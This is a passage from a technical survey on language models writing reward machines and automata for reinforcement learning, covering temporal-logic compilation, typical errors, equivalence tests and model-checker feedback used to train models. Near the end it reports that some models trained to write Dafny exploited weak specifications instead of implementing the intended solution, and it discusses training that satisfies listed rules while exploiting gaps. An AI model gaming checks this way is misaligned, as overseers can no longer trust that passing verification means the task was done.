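$$F\big(\text{key} \land X(\text{key}\;U\;(\text{door open} \land X F\,\text{goal}))\big),$$

meaning that at some point the agent has the key, keeps it until the door is open, and later reaches the goal. The formula doesn't mention dropping the key. The compiler nevertheless produces a transition from "holding the key" back to the start, because an agent that drops the key has to satisfy the whole formula afresh. The result has the same four stages as GPT-4o's machine, and value iteration can then supply the intermediate rewards, including the penalty for dropping the key.

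The second $X$ is easy to leave out. Without it, the compiled machine has a transition straight from "holding the key" to the end, taken if the door opens and the agent is at the goal in the same step. That can't happen in DoorKey, but the compiler has no information about the grid. Value iteration would give "holding the key" the same value as "door open", since both would be one transition from the end, and the agent would get no shaping reward for opening the door.

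Writing GPT-4o's exact rewards as pairs takes more effort. It is easiest in past-time LTL, another of the logics that Camacho and colleagues cover. Its operators look backwards, with $Y$ meaning "at the previous step", $H$ "at every step so far" and $O$ "at some step so far".

| Reward | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| +0.2 | $\text{key} \land \lnot Y\,\text{key} \land H\,\lnot\text{door open}$ | the agent has just picked up the key and the door has never been open |
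| −0.2 | $\lnot\text{key} \land Y\,\text{key} \land H\,\lnot\text{door open}$ | the agent has just lost the key and the door has never been open |
| +0.3 | $\text{door open} \land Y(\text{key} \land H\,\lnot\text{door open})$ | the door has just opened for the first time, with the key in hand |
| +1.0 | $\text{goal} \land Y O\,\text{door open}$ | the agent is at the goal, after the door was open |

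Four formulas replace four transitions, and the formulas are harder to write because each has to restate the circumstances that a machine state would record. Compiled separately, they need 4, 4, 4 and 3 states, so their product could have up to 192. Hardly any of those combinations can occur, and a program can remove the rest, but this is an indirect way to get a machine with four states. Temporal logic suits tasks where only completion matters. When the task is specified as a list of rewards and penalties by stage, writing the automaton directly is more natural.

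### Reading the result

For a ban or a set of independent goals, a temporal logic formula is easier to read than an automaton because it is shorter and its intention is immediately clear. For a sequence with setbacks, a table of states is easier to follow than nested operators, as the two versions of "avoid triangles until you are done" show.

Compilers usually just number the states, so the label doesn't help someone debug an agent stuck in state 417. Newer compilers, including the one behind SemLTL, label each state with the formula that remains to be satisfied, as in the table above. Like the sentences that the language model writes for each state in ARM-FM, these labels explain what the states mean, but they can't be inconsistent with the automaton because the compiler generates them.

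They also contain the rest of the task. Abate and colleagues test this in a small grid where the agent must fetch a parcel and then, depending on the task, a hammer or a wrench. Parcels lie in two rooms, and one-way conveyor belts prevent the agent from going back. An agent that knows only the current subtask, "get a parcel", must guess the room, so it succeeds at most half the time. SemLTL, whose input also reflects what comes after the parcel, quickly learned the optimal policy. An ARM-FM agent trained on both tasks would presumably have to guess too if the instruction for the first state mentioned only the parcel.

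Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, translate the formula back into English. After a language model has translated a requirement into LTL, fixed grammar rules turn the formula into a sentence, which the user confirms before anything else happens. Because the rules are mechanical, the sentence describes the formula as written, even if that formula is not the intended one. But the sentence may be clumsy, and it can hide a misplaced bracket. For example, "eventually blue holds and always triangle does not hold" fits both of the red-and-blue formulas. Bayat and colleagues leave measuring how much the confirmation step helps to future work.

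### What the evidence can settle

Their pipeline uses the formula to compute a controller for a known system, so it involves no reward or learning, but its first half, translating sentences into formulas, is the same as in the compiled route. They generated 897 random formulas, added rewritten versions and had language models phrase each one in several ways, which gave 5,900 sentence-formula pairs. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, with 68% to 69% of its formulas equivalent to the original. That share fell to 48% when the researchers replaced placeholders such as "prop_1" with coloured regions for a robot to visit, which is closer to a reward-machine task. Errors after translation were rare. The software found a controller for 97% of the correct formulas it could handle, and all of those controllers satisfied their formulas.

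Bayat and colleagues estimated how several measures of complexity relate to success at translating tasks into temporal logic, holding the other measures fixed. The strongest predictor was the size of the automaton that the formula compiles to. An increase of one standard deviation in that size cut the odds of a correct translation by a little more than half on average across five models, though the effect varied a lot between them. The models never saw or wrote those automata. Using a compiler means the model doesn't have to keep track of states and transitions, but tasks that need a big automaton seem to be hard to write as a formula too.

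These figures aren't comparable to Parac and Ardon's success rates for direct generation. Most of their tasks need only a handful of states, while the random formulas have up to 80 symbols and don't describe useful robot tasks. The prompts, models and scoring also differ.

A limited search found no published experiment that has one model write both a machine and a formula from the same task descriptions and compares the resulting rewards, though one may exist. The experiment would take little work, because Parac and Ardon already have expert machines for their tasks and a program that tests whether two machines accept the same traces. It would still need a prompt for LTLf and a compiler. The repeating triangle task would have to be left out or written in a richer language. The three robot tasks on which their single prompt failed every time would be the most interesting, because a compiler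 would handle the different orders that may have caused the failures.

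## What language models get wrong in the automata they write

Researchers have reported six kinds of error in automata that language models write for reinforcement learning.

| Kind of error | Example | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed output | One input leads to two different next states (RM-VLM) | A program compared the machine with an expert's |
| Missing transition | The UnlockPickup machine has no way back when the agent drops the key (ARM-FM) | A person noticed it |
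| Wrong order | The car has to pass intersection J first, though any route will do (LARL-RM) | The agent's rewards contradicted the DFA |
| Missing or surplus events | The KeyCorridor machine has too few events that mark progress (ARM-FM) | A person noticed it |
| Badly scaled rewards | The robot arm in Meta-World grasps the object and doesn't deliver it (ARM-FM) | An agent trained on the machine |
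| Faulty labeling code | "Entered the goal room" is true whenever the agent is in the five leftmost columns (ARM-FM) | The printed code shows it |

Malformed machines do the least harm, because a program can find them without any knowledge of the task. For example, in the 3D room that Parac and Ardon use, picking up a red box counts as both a "red" event and a "box" event. If one transition out of a state requires "red" and another requires "box", and they lead to different states, the pickup has two next states. Parac and Ardon prompt the model to make such conditions mutually exclusive, but some runs still produced machines that broke this rule.

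The other errors leave a machine that runs, so an agent can train on it for millions of steps before anyone suspects a fault. In *Designing FSMs Specifications from Requirements with GPT 4.0*, Nguena Timo, Rodriguez and Avellaneda (2026) divide transition errors more finely, into surplus transitions, missing transitions, wrong outputs and wrong next states. They find these by comparing a generated machine with a correct one state by state. In a reward machine, a wrong output is a wrong reward. They don't need categories for events or labeling code because the descriptions they give GPT-4o already name every input and output.

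Language models seem to leave out parts of an automaton more often than they add parts that don't belong. In *Structure- and Event-Driven Frameworks for State Machine Modeling with Large Language Models* (2026), Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o each modelled state machines from a single prompt. On average, both had higher precision (the share of what the model wrote that was correct) than recall (the share of the correct machine that the model wrote). For states, GPT-4o's precision was 0.87 and its recall was 0.76, so it left out about a quarter of the states it should have included.

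The labeling-code example comes from UnlockToUnlock, where the function tests whether the agent's column number is below five. This test is correct only if the goal room is always on the left. The function also contains the comment "Example check", although the prompt forbids comments.

### When two machines count as the same

Two machines are trace-equivalent if they give the same outputs for every input sequence. The names and number of their states don't matter, so a machine with a redundant state can be trace-equivalent to one without it.

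Nguena Timo and colleagues give an example with four states and two inputs, a and b. The machine moves from s1 to s2 on b, to s3 on a, and to s4 on b. In s4, a outputs 1 and returns the machine to s1. Every other input outputs 0 and leaves the state unchanged. As a reward machine, it would give a reward of 1 each time the agent completed b, a, b, a.

Suppose a language model copies this machine correctly except that the last transition leads to s2 instead of s1.

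| Input | b | a | b | a | a | b | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct machine | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Faulty machine | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

No shorter sequence distinguishes the two machines. The fault has no effect until the agent has completed the task once. After that, the faulty machine lets the agent skip a step on every lap.

A program can find such a sequence by running both machines side by side. It starts from the pair of initial states, follows each input in both machines and stops when their outputs differ. Two four-state machines have only 16 pairs of states, so the search is short. If the program visits every reachable pair without finding a difference, the machines are equivalent.

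Parac and Ardon use a somewhat weaker test. They multiply the sub-task machines together, translate any generated events into the expert's events, and check whether both machines have the same set of "minimal" accepting sequences of up to 15 events. If two machines differ, they differ on some sequence shorter than their combined number of states, so a limit of 15 is enough for machines with up to 16 states in total. In theory, the limit is slightly too low for two nine-state machines, such as those for opening the drawer and the window.

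More importantly, for the task of visiting three triangles repeatedly, the test compares only the sequences that complete one cycle. A machine with the fault in the table above would pass, because its first cycle is correct. Parac and Ardon also don't define "minimal", and the definition affects whether the test catches a machine that omits a ban on triangles. Such a machine accepts "red circle, green triangle, blue circle", and the expert's doesn't. If "minimal" means that the machine doesn't accept until the last step, this sequence counts and the test would catch the fault. If it means that no step can be left out, the sequence doesn't count, because the machine also accepts it without the triangle, and the faulty machine would pass.

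### Twelve tasks, ten runs each

This is how often Gemma-4-31B's machines matched the expert's in Parac and Ardon's test, with four tasks per environment.

| Environment | Sub-task machines, expert's events | Single machine, expert's events | Sub-task machines, model's own events |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeoGrid | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Robot scene | 40 of 40 | 10 of 40 | 38 of 40 |
| 3D room | 40 of 40 | 37 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
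| Total | 120 | 87 | 114 |

All six failures with the model's own events were malformed machines. Two came from the task of opening the drawer and the window. The other four came from the 3D room, three of them on the task of picking up six objects in an order set by colour. A program could check each machine for overlapping conditions, reject any that have them, and prompt the model again. If each attempt at the six-object task fails 30% of the time, three attempts in a row all fail less than 3% of the time.

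Across all the runs, the model proposed 173 events and used all but one in at least one of its machines.

The 120 out of 120 is impressive, but the prompt contains a lot of help. The "physical constraints" for the 3D room include an instruction to add transitions to the rejecting state for every out-of-order pickup, and those for GeoGrid include one to make the last required visit lead straight to the accepting state. These are instructions for designing the machine, and they read as if Parac and Ardon had added them after seeing particular mistakes. The score therefore measures the model together with a prompt written by people who also wrote the reference machines.

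Ten runs on each task also measure the model's consistency more than its ability to handle a new task. A generator that failed on one task in ten would still have a 28% chance of no failures on twelve randomly chosen tasks.

### A thousand tasks with a model as judge

Creus Castanyer and colleagues tested far more tasks but checked the results less reliably. They had open models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Mistral families write a machine, labeling functions and state instructions for each of the first 1,000 tasks of an XLand-MiniGrid benchmark. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, a language model that hadn't written any of the results, scored them.

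Larger models did better, and Qwen3-32B was much more likely than the small models to get everything right. Mistral-Small was better at writing a valid machine than at writing correct labeling code, and a machine with the right structure is of little use if its events fire at the wrong time.

In one sample task, putting a blue pyramid next to a purple square turns them into a red circle, which the agent must take to a green goal. A yellow circle is also present and can make the task unsolvable. To score a machine for this task, the judge itself has to follow the chain of rules, compare it with the machine's transitions and check that the Python functions detect each stage.

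*NILE* (2026) gives a rough idea of how often a judge might be wrong. A language model judged whether English descriptions of formal languages were accurate, and it was right about 95% of the time. If the XLand judge were equally reliable and 950 of the 1,000 machines were correct, it would reject about 48 correct machines and about 48 faulty ones, so half its rejections would be mistakes. Such a judge can show that one generator is much better than another, but it can't measure a low error rate. It may also make mistakes similar to those of the generators, particularly Qwen3-32B, which belongs to the same model family as the judge.

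A script could have done some of this work by playing a known solution in the simulator and checking that the generated machine advanced at the right moments. This is possible because XLand-MiniGrid builds each task from 14 types of goal and 11 types of rule, all with exact definitions. Agents learned from the machines for ten of the tasks, which is a little evidence that those machines advanced when they should.

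### Faults that people corrected

Creus Castanyer and colleagues also list where a person stepped in.

| Environment | What a person did |
|---|---|
| DoorKey | Checked the machine and changed nothing |
| UnlockPickup | Asked for the missing transition when the agent drops the key |
| BlockedUnlockPickup | Changed nothing |
| KeyCorridor | Asked for intermediate rewards |
| Craftium | Changed nothing |
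| XLand-MiniGrid | Changed nothing in any of the 1,000 machines |
| Meta-World | Rescaled the reward values |

Leaving out XLand-MiniGrid, where only the judge checked the machines, a person had to correct three of the six.

The critic's checklist covered two of the three faults, the dropped key and KeyCorridor's sparse rewards, so the critic evidently misses some faults it is instructed to look for.

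In Meta-World, the states and events were fine, but the rewards led the agent into a local optimum, where it grasped the object without moving it to the target. The problem appeared only after an agent was trained. A checker that looked only at the order of states and events would have missed it. With the rescaled rewards, the agent can still collect reward by repeating a loop.

"Changed nothing" also means only that the agents learned well enough without help. Craftium and BlockedUnlockPickup are in this group even though their printed machines have faults, so the count of three is a lower limit on the number of faulty machines.

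The list has no row for UnlockToUnlock, one of the three hard MiniGrid puzzles on which Creus Castanyer and colleagues report that every other method failed. Their proof sketch mentions an "UnlockPickup" machine with the event `lost_y_key` and a penalty of 0.1. Both details match the printed UnlockToUnlock machine, so the two names may refer to the same environment. If they do, people helped to write the machines for two of the three hard puzzles, UnlockToUnlock and KeyCorridor.

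### Accuracy and the number of states

*Beyond Memorization* (Shelat, Raval and colleagues, 2026) tested language models outside reinforcement learning, on larger or less familiar automata. GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast were asked to construct DFAs from descriptions or regular expressions. Any correct DFA counted, even if it had more states than necessary.

| Problems | Number | Accuracy across the three models |
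|---|---|---|
| Factual questions about automata | 50 | 100% |
| Construction problems published online with solutions | 90 | 84% to 90% |
| New construction problems | 180 | 21% to 59% |

They wrote 60 of the new problems by hand, combining several constraints in each. For the other 120, they generated random nondeterministic automata with five to eight states and converted them into regular expressions. A standard algorithm gave the correct DFA for each. They classed 51 of the 120 as hard, which generally means a deeply nested expression and a DFA with at least 13 states.

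Shelat and colleagues conclude that the models mostly recall familiar constructions. In their main example, all three models built a correct DFA for strings of a's and b's whose third-to-last letter is a, but failed when the a had to be fourth from last and "bb" could not appear before any a. The second language also needs a larger DFA, with at least 17 states instead of 8, because the automaton has to remember one more letter and track the ban on "bb". The models may therefore have failed because of the larger size, the unfamiliarity, or both.

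The errors included mishandled repetition, constraints lost when the model combined them with others, and unnecessary states. Asking the models to reason step by step didn't solve the problem. Hints in three stages, each revealing more about what was wrong, helped with shallow mistakes but not reliably with automata whose parts contradicted each other. This suggests that ARM-FM's rounds of criticism will also work better for a missing transition than for a machine with the wrong overall design.

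Most reward-machine tasks are easier than the new problems. A task such as "red, then blue, never a triangle" has the form of a textbook exercise, and its events have meanings, unlike the letters a and b. The accuracy of 84% to 90% on published problems is therefore probably the better guide to how models do on these tasks, though it still means at least one in ten answers is wrong.

In hardware design, *LLM-FSM* (2026) tests whether language models can write the code for a state machine from its specification. Average accuracy across the models tested fell sharply as the number of states and transitions increased. Within the same family, larger models did better than smaller ones. The errors included missing, surplus and reordered transitions, and leaving a state too early or too late. A similar timing error would occur in a reward machine if an event that holds for several steps moved the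 machine through two stages at once.

A machine with fewer states can be harder to write. When Gemma-4-31B wrote whole machines from a single prompt, it always got the nine-state machine for opening the drawer and window wrong, and always got the ten-state GeoGrid machine for visiting six objects in colour order right. The difference may lie in the transitions. The GeoGrid machine has 12 transitions that advance the task, and no visit can be undone. The nine-state machine is the product of two three-state machines, one for the drawer and one for the window. Because a drawer or window can close or lock again, each of these has four transitions, two forward and two back, and their product has at least 24.

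Writing one machine per sub-task removed this difficulty. So the size of the final machine needn't matter if the model can describe the task in independent parts, even though Bayat and colleagues found that random formulas were harder to write when they compiled to larger automata.

The notation also affects accuracy. In *NILE*, a language model translated English descriptions of formal languages into regular expressions or grammars, and a program checked whether the results were equivalent to the right answer. The model's translations were correct 80% of the time. With an intermediate notation designed for such descriptions, they were correct 92% of the time, and two more examples in the prompt raised accuracy further. Grammars did especially badly because they have to express counting through recursion, so the gap overstates the weakness of regular expressions.

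Newer models will probably make fewer of these errors on short tasks. o3 had no trouble with the GeoGrid machine that GPT-4o always got wrong. GPT-4o also wrote the machines that people had to correct in ARM-FM, so those three corrections may overstate how often a current model would need help. There is little evidence about longer tasks, because almost none of the reward machines in these tests has more than about a dozen states.

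## Checking automata with a model checker and training on the verdicts

A critic or human reviewer may overlook a fault in a generated automaton, while a model checker searches every behaviour the automaton allows and either proves that a given property holds or returns a behaviour that violates it. Yunhao Yang, Ufuk Topcu and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin have used model checkers on automata from language models since GLM2FSA in 2022, first to correct prompts and later to train the models. Nearly all these automata are controllers, which choose an agent's actions, so the method needs some changes before it applies to reward machines.

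### What the checker receives and returns

Yang and colleagues check GLM2FSA's controllers with NuSMV, a widely used model checker. The check has five parts:

1. The controller $\mathcal{C}$, which GLM2FSA's rules build from the language model's steps.
2. A model $\mathcal{M}$ of the environment, which a person supplies. This is also an automaton. Each state is a situation with a label that lists the events that hold in it, and the transitions show which situations can follow, depending on what the controller does.
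3. The product $\mathcal{M} \otimes \mathcal{C}$, whose states are pairs $(p,q)$ of a situation and a controller state. In each pair, the controller reads the events in $p$, takes an action and moves to a state $q'$, while the environment moves to a situation $p'$. If the model allows several next situations, the product includes all of them.
4. A property $\Phi$ in LTL.
5. The verdict on whether every run of the product satisfies the property, written $\mathcal{M} \otimes \mathcal{C} \models \Phi$. If some run doesn't, the checker returns it as a counterexample.

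The product has finitely many states, so if any endless run violates the property, then so does one that follows a finite path and then repeats a loop forever. The checker only has to look for runs of that shape.

### A pedestrian who crosses on red

GPT-3's controller for crossing at a traffic light locates the light, waits for green, looks both ways and crosses once no car is coming. The property is

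$$\big(\text{traffic light} \land G F(\text{green} \land \lnot\text{car come})\big) \rightarrow F\,\text{goal}.$$

$GF$ means "infinitely often". If there is a traffic light, and it is infinitely often green while no car is present, the pedestrian must eventually reach the other side. Without the second condition, a careful controller would fail this requirement if the light stayed red forever.

The first check produced a counterexample that stayed in the starting situation forever. The environment model requires the pedestrian to approach the crossing, and the controller had no such action. The user asked GPT-3 to add the action, and GPT-3 replaced "locate the traffic light" with it.

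The second check also failed. This table shows a run of the kind that the checker found.

| Moment | Light | Cars | What the controller does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | red | none | approaches the crossing |
| 2 | green | coming | stops waiting for the light |
| 3 | green | coming | looks both ways |
| 4 | green | coming | waits for the cars to pass |
| 5 | red | none | crosses |

The controller checks the light only once. The user asked GPT-3 to make crossing depend on both conditions at once, and GPT-3 changed the last step so that the controller crosses if no cars are coming and the light is green. The repaired controller waits at moment 5 and crosses at the next moment when both conditions hold. It passed the third check.

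The checker found both faults, but a person interpreted the counterexamples and told GPT-3 which action or condition was missing. The same happened in a second example, on rebooting a modem and a router. GPT-3 had left out a wait that the internet provider's instructions require, and the user had to ask for it twice, once for each device.

GLM2FSA can also repair a controller automatically, without using the content of the counterexample. If a controller fails, the algorithm prompts GPT-3 for the substeps of each step, rebuilds the controller and checks it again, repeating this up to a maximum depth. It then removes any substeps the controller does not need to pass. For a road without a traffic light, this produced a controller that passed. The pruning also removed the flaw that could send a pedestrian back across the road.

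### Ranking answers by the rules they satisfy

Yang, Bhatt and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback*, use the verdicts to train the language model itself. Their method, DPO-AF, has six steps:

1. Prompt Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, for the steps of a driving task, and sample several answers.
2. Prompt the model again to rewrite each answer with a fixed list of ten events (such as "car from left") and four actions (stop, turn left, turn right, go straight).
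3. Turn each rewritten answer into a controller with GLM2FSA's rules.
4. Check each controller in an environment model against 15 traffic rules in LTL.
5. For every two answers to the same task, prefer the one that satisfies more rules. With $m$ answers to each of $N$ tasks, this gives at most $N \cdot m(m-1)/2$ pairs.
6. Train the model on the pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that people normally use with human preferences.

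Suppose $x$ is the task, $y_w$ the preferred answer and $y_l$ the other one. DPO compares the model with a frozen copy of itself from before training:

$$\Delta = \log\frac{P_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{P_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}.$$

$\Delta$ is positive if training has made the preferred answer more likely relative to the other one. The training loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and the constant $\beta$ controls how strongly the frozen copy restrains the change. The loss falls as $\Delta$ rises. The verdicts affect training only through the choice of $y_w$ and $y_l$, so the model never receives a counterexample.

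Yang and colleagues trained on about 3,000 pairs. Their environment models cover an ordinary traffic light, a light with a left-turn signal, a two-way stop sign, a roundabout and a junction with a wide median. After training, the share of the 15 rules that the controllers satisfied rose from 60% to above 90%, both on tasks in the training set and on held-out tasks. They also ran controllers in Carla, a driving simulator, and checked the recorded runs against the first five rules. Runs satisfied each of the five more often after training.

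One example is turning right at a traffic light. Before training, the model's controller checked the light, then cars from the left, then pedestrians, and then turned. The checker found a run in which the light turned red and a car arrived from the left while the controller was still on the pedestrian step. After training, the controller checks for cars and pedestrians at the same moment and turns only if there are neither, and it satisfies all 15 rules.

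The 90% score depends heavily on which rules are on the list. A car that never moves satisfies 12 of the 15, or 80%, which is better than the model did before training. The three rules it breaks require the car to move at some point after a green light (two rules) or at a clear stop sign (one rule). Every rule also counts the same, so DPO would train the model to prefer an answer that turns right into pedestrians but breaks no other rule over one that never moves and breaks three. The published examples do complete their turns, so training evidently didn't produce cars that never move, but the average score alone can't rule that out.

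### Later versions

In the group's next version, *Joint Verification and Refinement of Language Models for Safety-Constrained Planning* (Yang, Ward and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4o-mini writes short robot programs that call functions such as `pedestrian_observed()` and `stop()`. An algorithm parses each program and converts it into an automaton for the checker, using fixed rules for each programming keyword. The robot therefore executes the same program the checker approved, with no separate step that rewrites prose as events.

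The check exposed an error in a program for fetching a backpack from a lounge. The robot was supposed to ask for help only if both a person and the backpack were there. In the counterexample, a person answers "no" but takes the backpack, and the robot asks the next person for it without checking that it is still there.

The model was trained on programs that passed every rule, rather than on ranked pairs, using only 100 examples. The probability of satisfying the three driving rules rose by over 50%, to nearly 100%, but one worked example in the prompt did equally well without training. On other robots, with 20 programs per task, the average improvement was 30%.

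The same paper proves a theorem meant to reduce checking. According to the theorem, if several plans each satisfy a safety property (one that a finite run can violate, such as "never do X"), and no join between two plans violates it, then any sequence of the plans satisfies it too. As stated, the theorem is too strong. Take the property "hand over at most one parcel" and two plans that each hand over one. Each plan satisfies the property and the join doesn't violate it, but the sequence hands over two parcels. The proof treats the second plan as if nothing had happened before it. The theorem holds for the paper's own rules, which relate only neighbouring steps, such as not driving in the step after a pedestrian appears, but it would fail for a rule such as "give this reward at most once".

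*LAD-VF* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2025) changes the prompt and leaves the language model's weights fixed. GPT-4o writes the controller directly in NuSMV's input language. The loss is the share of rules the controller breaks, so breaking 3 of 15 rules gives 0.2. A second language model criticizes the prompt based on this loss, and a third call rewrites the prompt. After ten rounds of 20 samples each, the average share of rules satisfied on test tasks rose from 0.32 to 0.86. This table compares the approach with alternatives, including the 2023 training method.

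| Method | Driving test tasks | Outdoor robot | Indoor robot | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules listed in the prompt | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Worked examples in the prompt | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Training on ranked pairs (2023) | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Prompt rewritten from verdicts | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.85 |

Training scored highest on the tasks it was meant for, but the rewritten prompt carried over better to the indoor robot and the arm. The evidence for the second result is weak, because only one formula is listed as a rule for the arm and each robot had 20 tasks, so the gap between 0.85 and 0.75 is two plans. The 0.86 score seems to come from runs with three rules, although the description of the set-up gives 15, because the same figure appears in a test that varied the number of rules. With ten rules, the score after ten rounds was 0.71.

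Two systems in this line of work use images. The 2024 system by Yang, Neary and Topcu has an image detector, and a 2025 framework by Bhatt and others is for planning with models that take images as well as text. Yang and colleagues list the 2025 framework among the methods that refine a model using verification outcomes. LAD-VF accepts only text.

Two works from 2026 use the same idea with other checkers. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) trains a model to write planning problems in PDDL, a standard language for them. A planning program, run in advance, supplies the DPO preferences, which favour problems that it can solve and that are close in quality to reference solutions. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, trained open models to write programs in Dafny, a language whose programs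 can be proved correct against written specifications. The verified reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but some models exploited weak specifications instead of implementing the intended solution, which is the risk that the motionless car illustrates.

### What a pass leaves open

Passing the model checker shows only that an automaton satisfies the properties somebody wrote down. The first traffic rule, $G(\text{pedestrian} \rightarrow F\,\text{stop})$, requires the car to stop at some point after a pedestrian appears. A car that drives past the pedestrian and stops a mile later still satisfies this rule. Other rules forbid going straight or turning right into a pedestrian, but none of the 15 forbids turning left into one. Yang and colleagues used the first rule again in 2025, as the only rule in a step-by-step demonstration on a real robot.

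A left-turn example in the 2023 paper shows how training can exploit such gaps. The original answer was to wait for the green arrow, wait for oncoming traffic to clear, then turn. It failed the rule on turning without a green arrow, presumably because the arrow can go out during the second wait. The retrained answer turns as soon as the arrow is green, without checking for oncoming cars, and passes all 15 rules. Turning this way is legal, since oncoming traffic should have a red light, but the retrained car would no longer wait for a driver who ran that light.

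The pass also depends on the environment model. One rule forbids turning left while a car is coming from the left, whatever the arrow shows. The retrained controller never checks for such a car, so it can pass only if the model has no car from the left during a green arrow. Yang and colleagues prove that a pass carries over to the real system if the model includes every change of events that the system allows. To ensure this, they suggest conservatively connecting every state of the model to every other. With ten events, that means $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ states and about a million transitions. Such a model also makes progress hard to prove, because it allows a light that never turns green. The check also assumes that every action succeeds.

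The NuSMV code printed for GLM2FSA is a clearer case. It assumes that no car ever comes while the pedestrian light is green, and it treats crossing as a single step, so no car can arrive when the pedestrian is halfway across. The code also seems to contain a mistake, because if the light is red, the controller moves to the state for roads without a light, where it crosses as soon as no car is coming. The check can't detect this because neither the file's environment model nor its property penalises crossing on red.

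The verdict can also depend on timing. In the mathematical definition, the controller reads the events and acts in the same instant, but in the NuSMV code printed in the 2023 paper, the events at one step determine the action at the next. If the code is read literally, the retrained right-turn controller can turn just as a pedestrian steps out, because the way was clear one step earlier. This violates a rule printed directly below the controller. Real cars also have a delay like this.

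Finally, a model checker assumes that events are detected correctly. Yang and colleagues argue that their controllers keep the same guarantee on real roads because Grounded SAM, an image-recognition system, was about as accurate on real photographs as on images from the Carla simulator. That is a reason to expect similar behaviour in both settings, but if the detector misses one pedestrian in ten in each, the controller is equally unsafe in both, and the proof covers neither. Wrong labeling code causes the same problem. The faulty goal-room function in UnlockToUnlock would not affect the check, because the checker uses the event's name and not its code.

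### Checking a reward machine

A controller is correct if all its behaviours are acceptable, but a reward machine doesn't choose actions. The agent can do whatever the environment allows, so a property such as "never touch a triangle" would fail for every reward machine. The property must instead be about when the machine gives reward.

Take the GeoGrid task "reach red, then blue, never touch a triangle", and the faulty machine that ignores triangles in u1. The environment model can be very simple, with GeoGrid's seven possible labels in any order. The machine has four states, so the product has at most 28. The property is

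$$G(\text{triangle} \rightarrow G\,\lnot\text{paid}),$$

where "paid" is true on the step when the machine gives its reward of 1. The checker would return a counterexample like this one.

| Agent touches | Faulty machine | Repaired machine |
|---|---|---|
| red circle | u0 → u1 | u0 → u1 |
| green triangle | stays in u1 | u1 → uR (rejecting) |
| blue circle | u1 → uA, pays 1 | stays in uR |

The same method would catch KeyCorridor's early finish if it checked that the machine ends only when the agent is at the goal. It would not catch the Meta-World loop that gains reward on each pass, because LTL can't add up rewards. Finding that loop takes a separate program, such as value iteration.

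A machine that never gives a reward also satisfies the triangle property. To rule this out, one can check the property $G\,\lnot\text{paid}$ ("the machine never gives a reward"), which should fail. The counterexample is then a sequence of events that earns the reward, and a person can read it to see whether it completes the task. This may be the most useful single check for a generated machine, because interpreting the result takes no knowledge of logic.

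The training methods would carry over with the same changes. A language model could write several machines for a task, a checker could count the properties that each satisfies, and DPO could train the model on pairs ranked by that count. The published results above concern controllers or programs, so they don't show how much this would improve reward machines, or whether agents would learn faster from them. Properties are most useful when they describe only part of the task, because if somebody can write the whole task as a formula, a compiler can build the machine from it directly.

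Creus Castanyer and colleagues suggest in their conclusion that formal verification could reduce or remove ARM-FM's dependence on human reviewers. A brief search of papers since June 2025 found none that do this for reward machines written by a language model. A person would still have to write the properties and the environment model, probably once for each environment, which is less work than reviewing every machine. If the language model wrote those too, it could misread the task the same way each time, and the faulty machine would pass verification.

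## Correcting the machine from the agent's own experience

LARL-RM, a 2024 method by Meshkat Alsadat and colleagues, tests an automaton against the rewards that the agent receives during training, rather than against written properties, as a model checker does. The environment gives the true reward at every step, but the rule that determines it is hidden from both the agent and the language model. That rule is itself a reward machine, which the algorithm has to reconstruct from traces.

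The language model's DFA serves only as advice about which traces can end in a positive reward. AdvisoRL, an algorithm from 2021, used the same kind of advice from a human expert.

### What the advice rules out

Suppose the true reward machine $\mathcal{A}$ gives the rewards $r_1 \dots r_k$ for the labels $l_1 \dots l_k$. A DFA $\mathcal{D}$ is compatible with $\mathcal{A}$ if, for every such sequence,

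$$r_k > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; l_1 \dots l_k \in L(\mathcal{D}),$$

where $L(\mathcal{D})$ is the set of traces that the DFA accepts. No reward can therefore contradict a DFA that accepts too much. The agent can discover an incompatible one by earning a reward on a trace that it rejects.

LARL-RM's DFA also never gives the agent any reward. It only prevents the algorithm from considering machines that give a positive reward in the wrong place. A machine with one state that never gives a reward is compatible with every DFA, so the advice probably does little until the agent has earned its first positive reward. In a sparse-reward task like DoorKey, earning that first reward is the hard part, and ARM-FM's intermediate rewards do help with it.

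### The training loop

1. The algorithm prompts GPT-3.5-Turbo for a DFA. It then sets up a reward machine that is compatible with the DFA, and one Q-function for each machine state.
2. The agent completes an episode, learning with QRM, and the algorithm records the labels $\lambda$ and the rewards $\rho$.
3. The algorithm runs its current machine on $\lambda$. If the machine's rewards differ from $\rho$, the trace is a counterexample, and the algorithm adds it to a sample $X$.
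4. After a new counterexample, the algorithm looks in $X$ for a trace that earned a positive reward although the DFA rejects it. If there is one and some of the query budget $\mathcal{J}$ remains, it adds the trace to the prompt, requests a new DFA and reduces the budget by one.
5. It finds the smallest reward machine that reproduces every trace in $X$ and is compatible with the DFA. It then resets the Q-functions, and training continues with the new machine.

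The comparison in step 3 catches errors in the DFA as well as in the machine. Because the current machine is compatible with the DFA, it can't predict a positive reward for a trace that the DFA rejects. If the environment gives a positive reward for such a trace, the prediction is wrong and the trace enters the sample.

The agent loses everything it has learned with each correction, because the states of the new machine may not correspond to those of the old one. Good advice can therefore save time by reducing the number of corrections.

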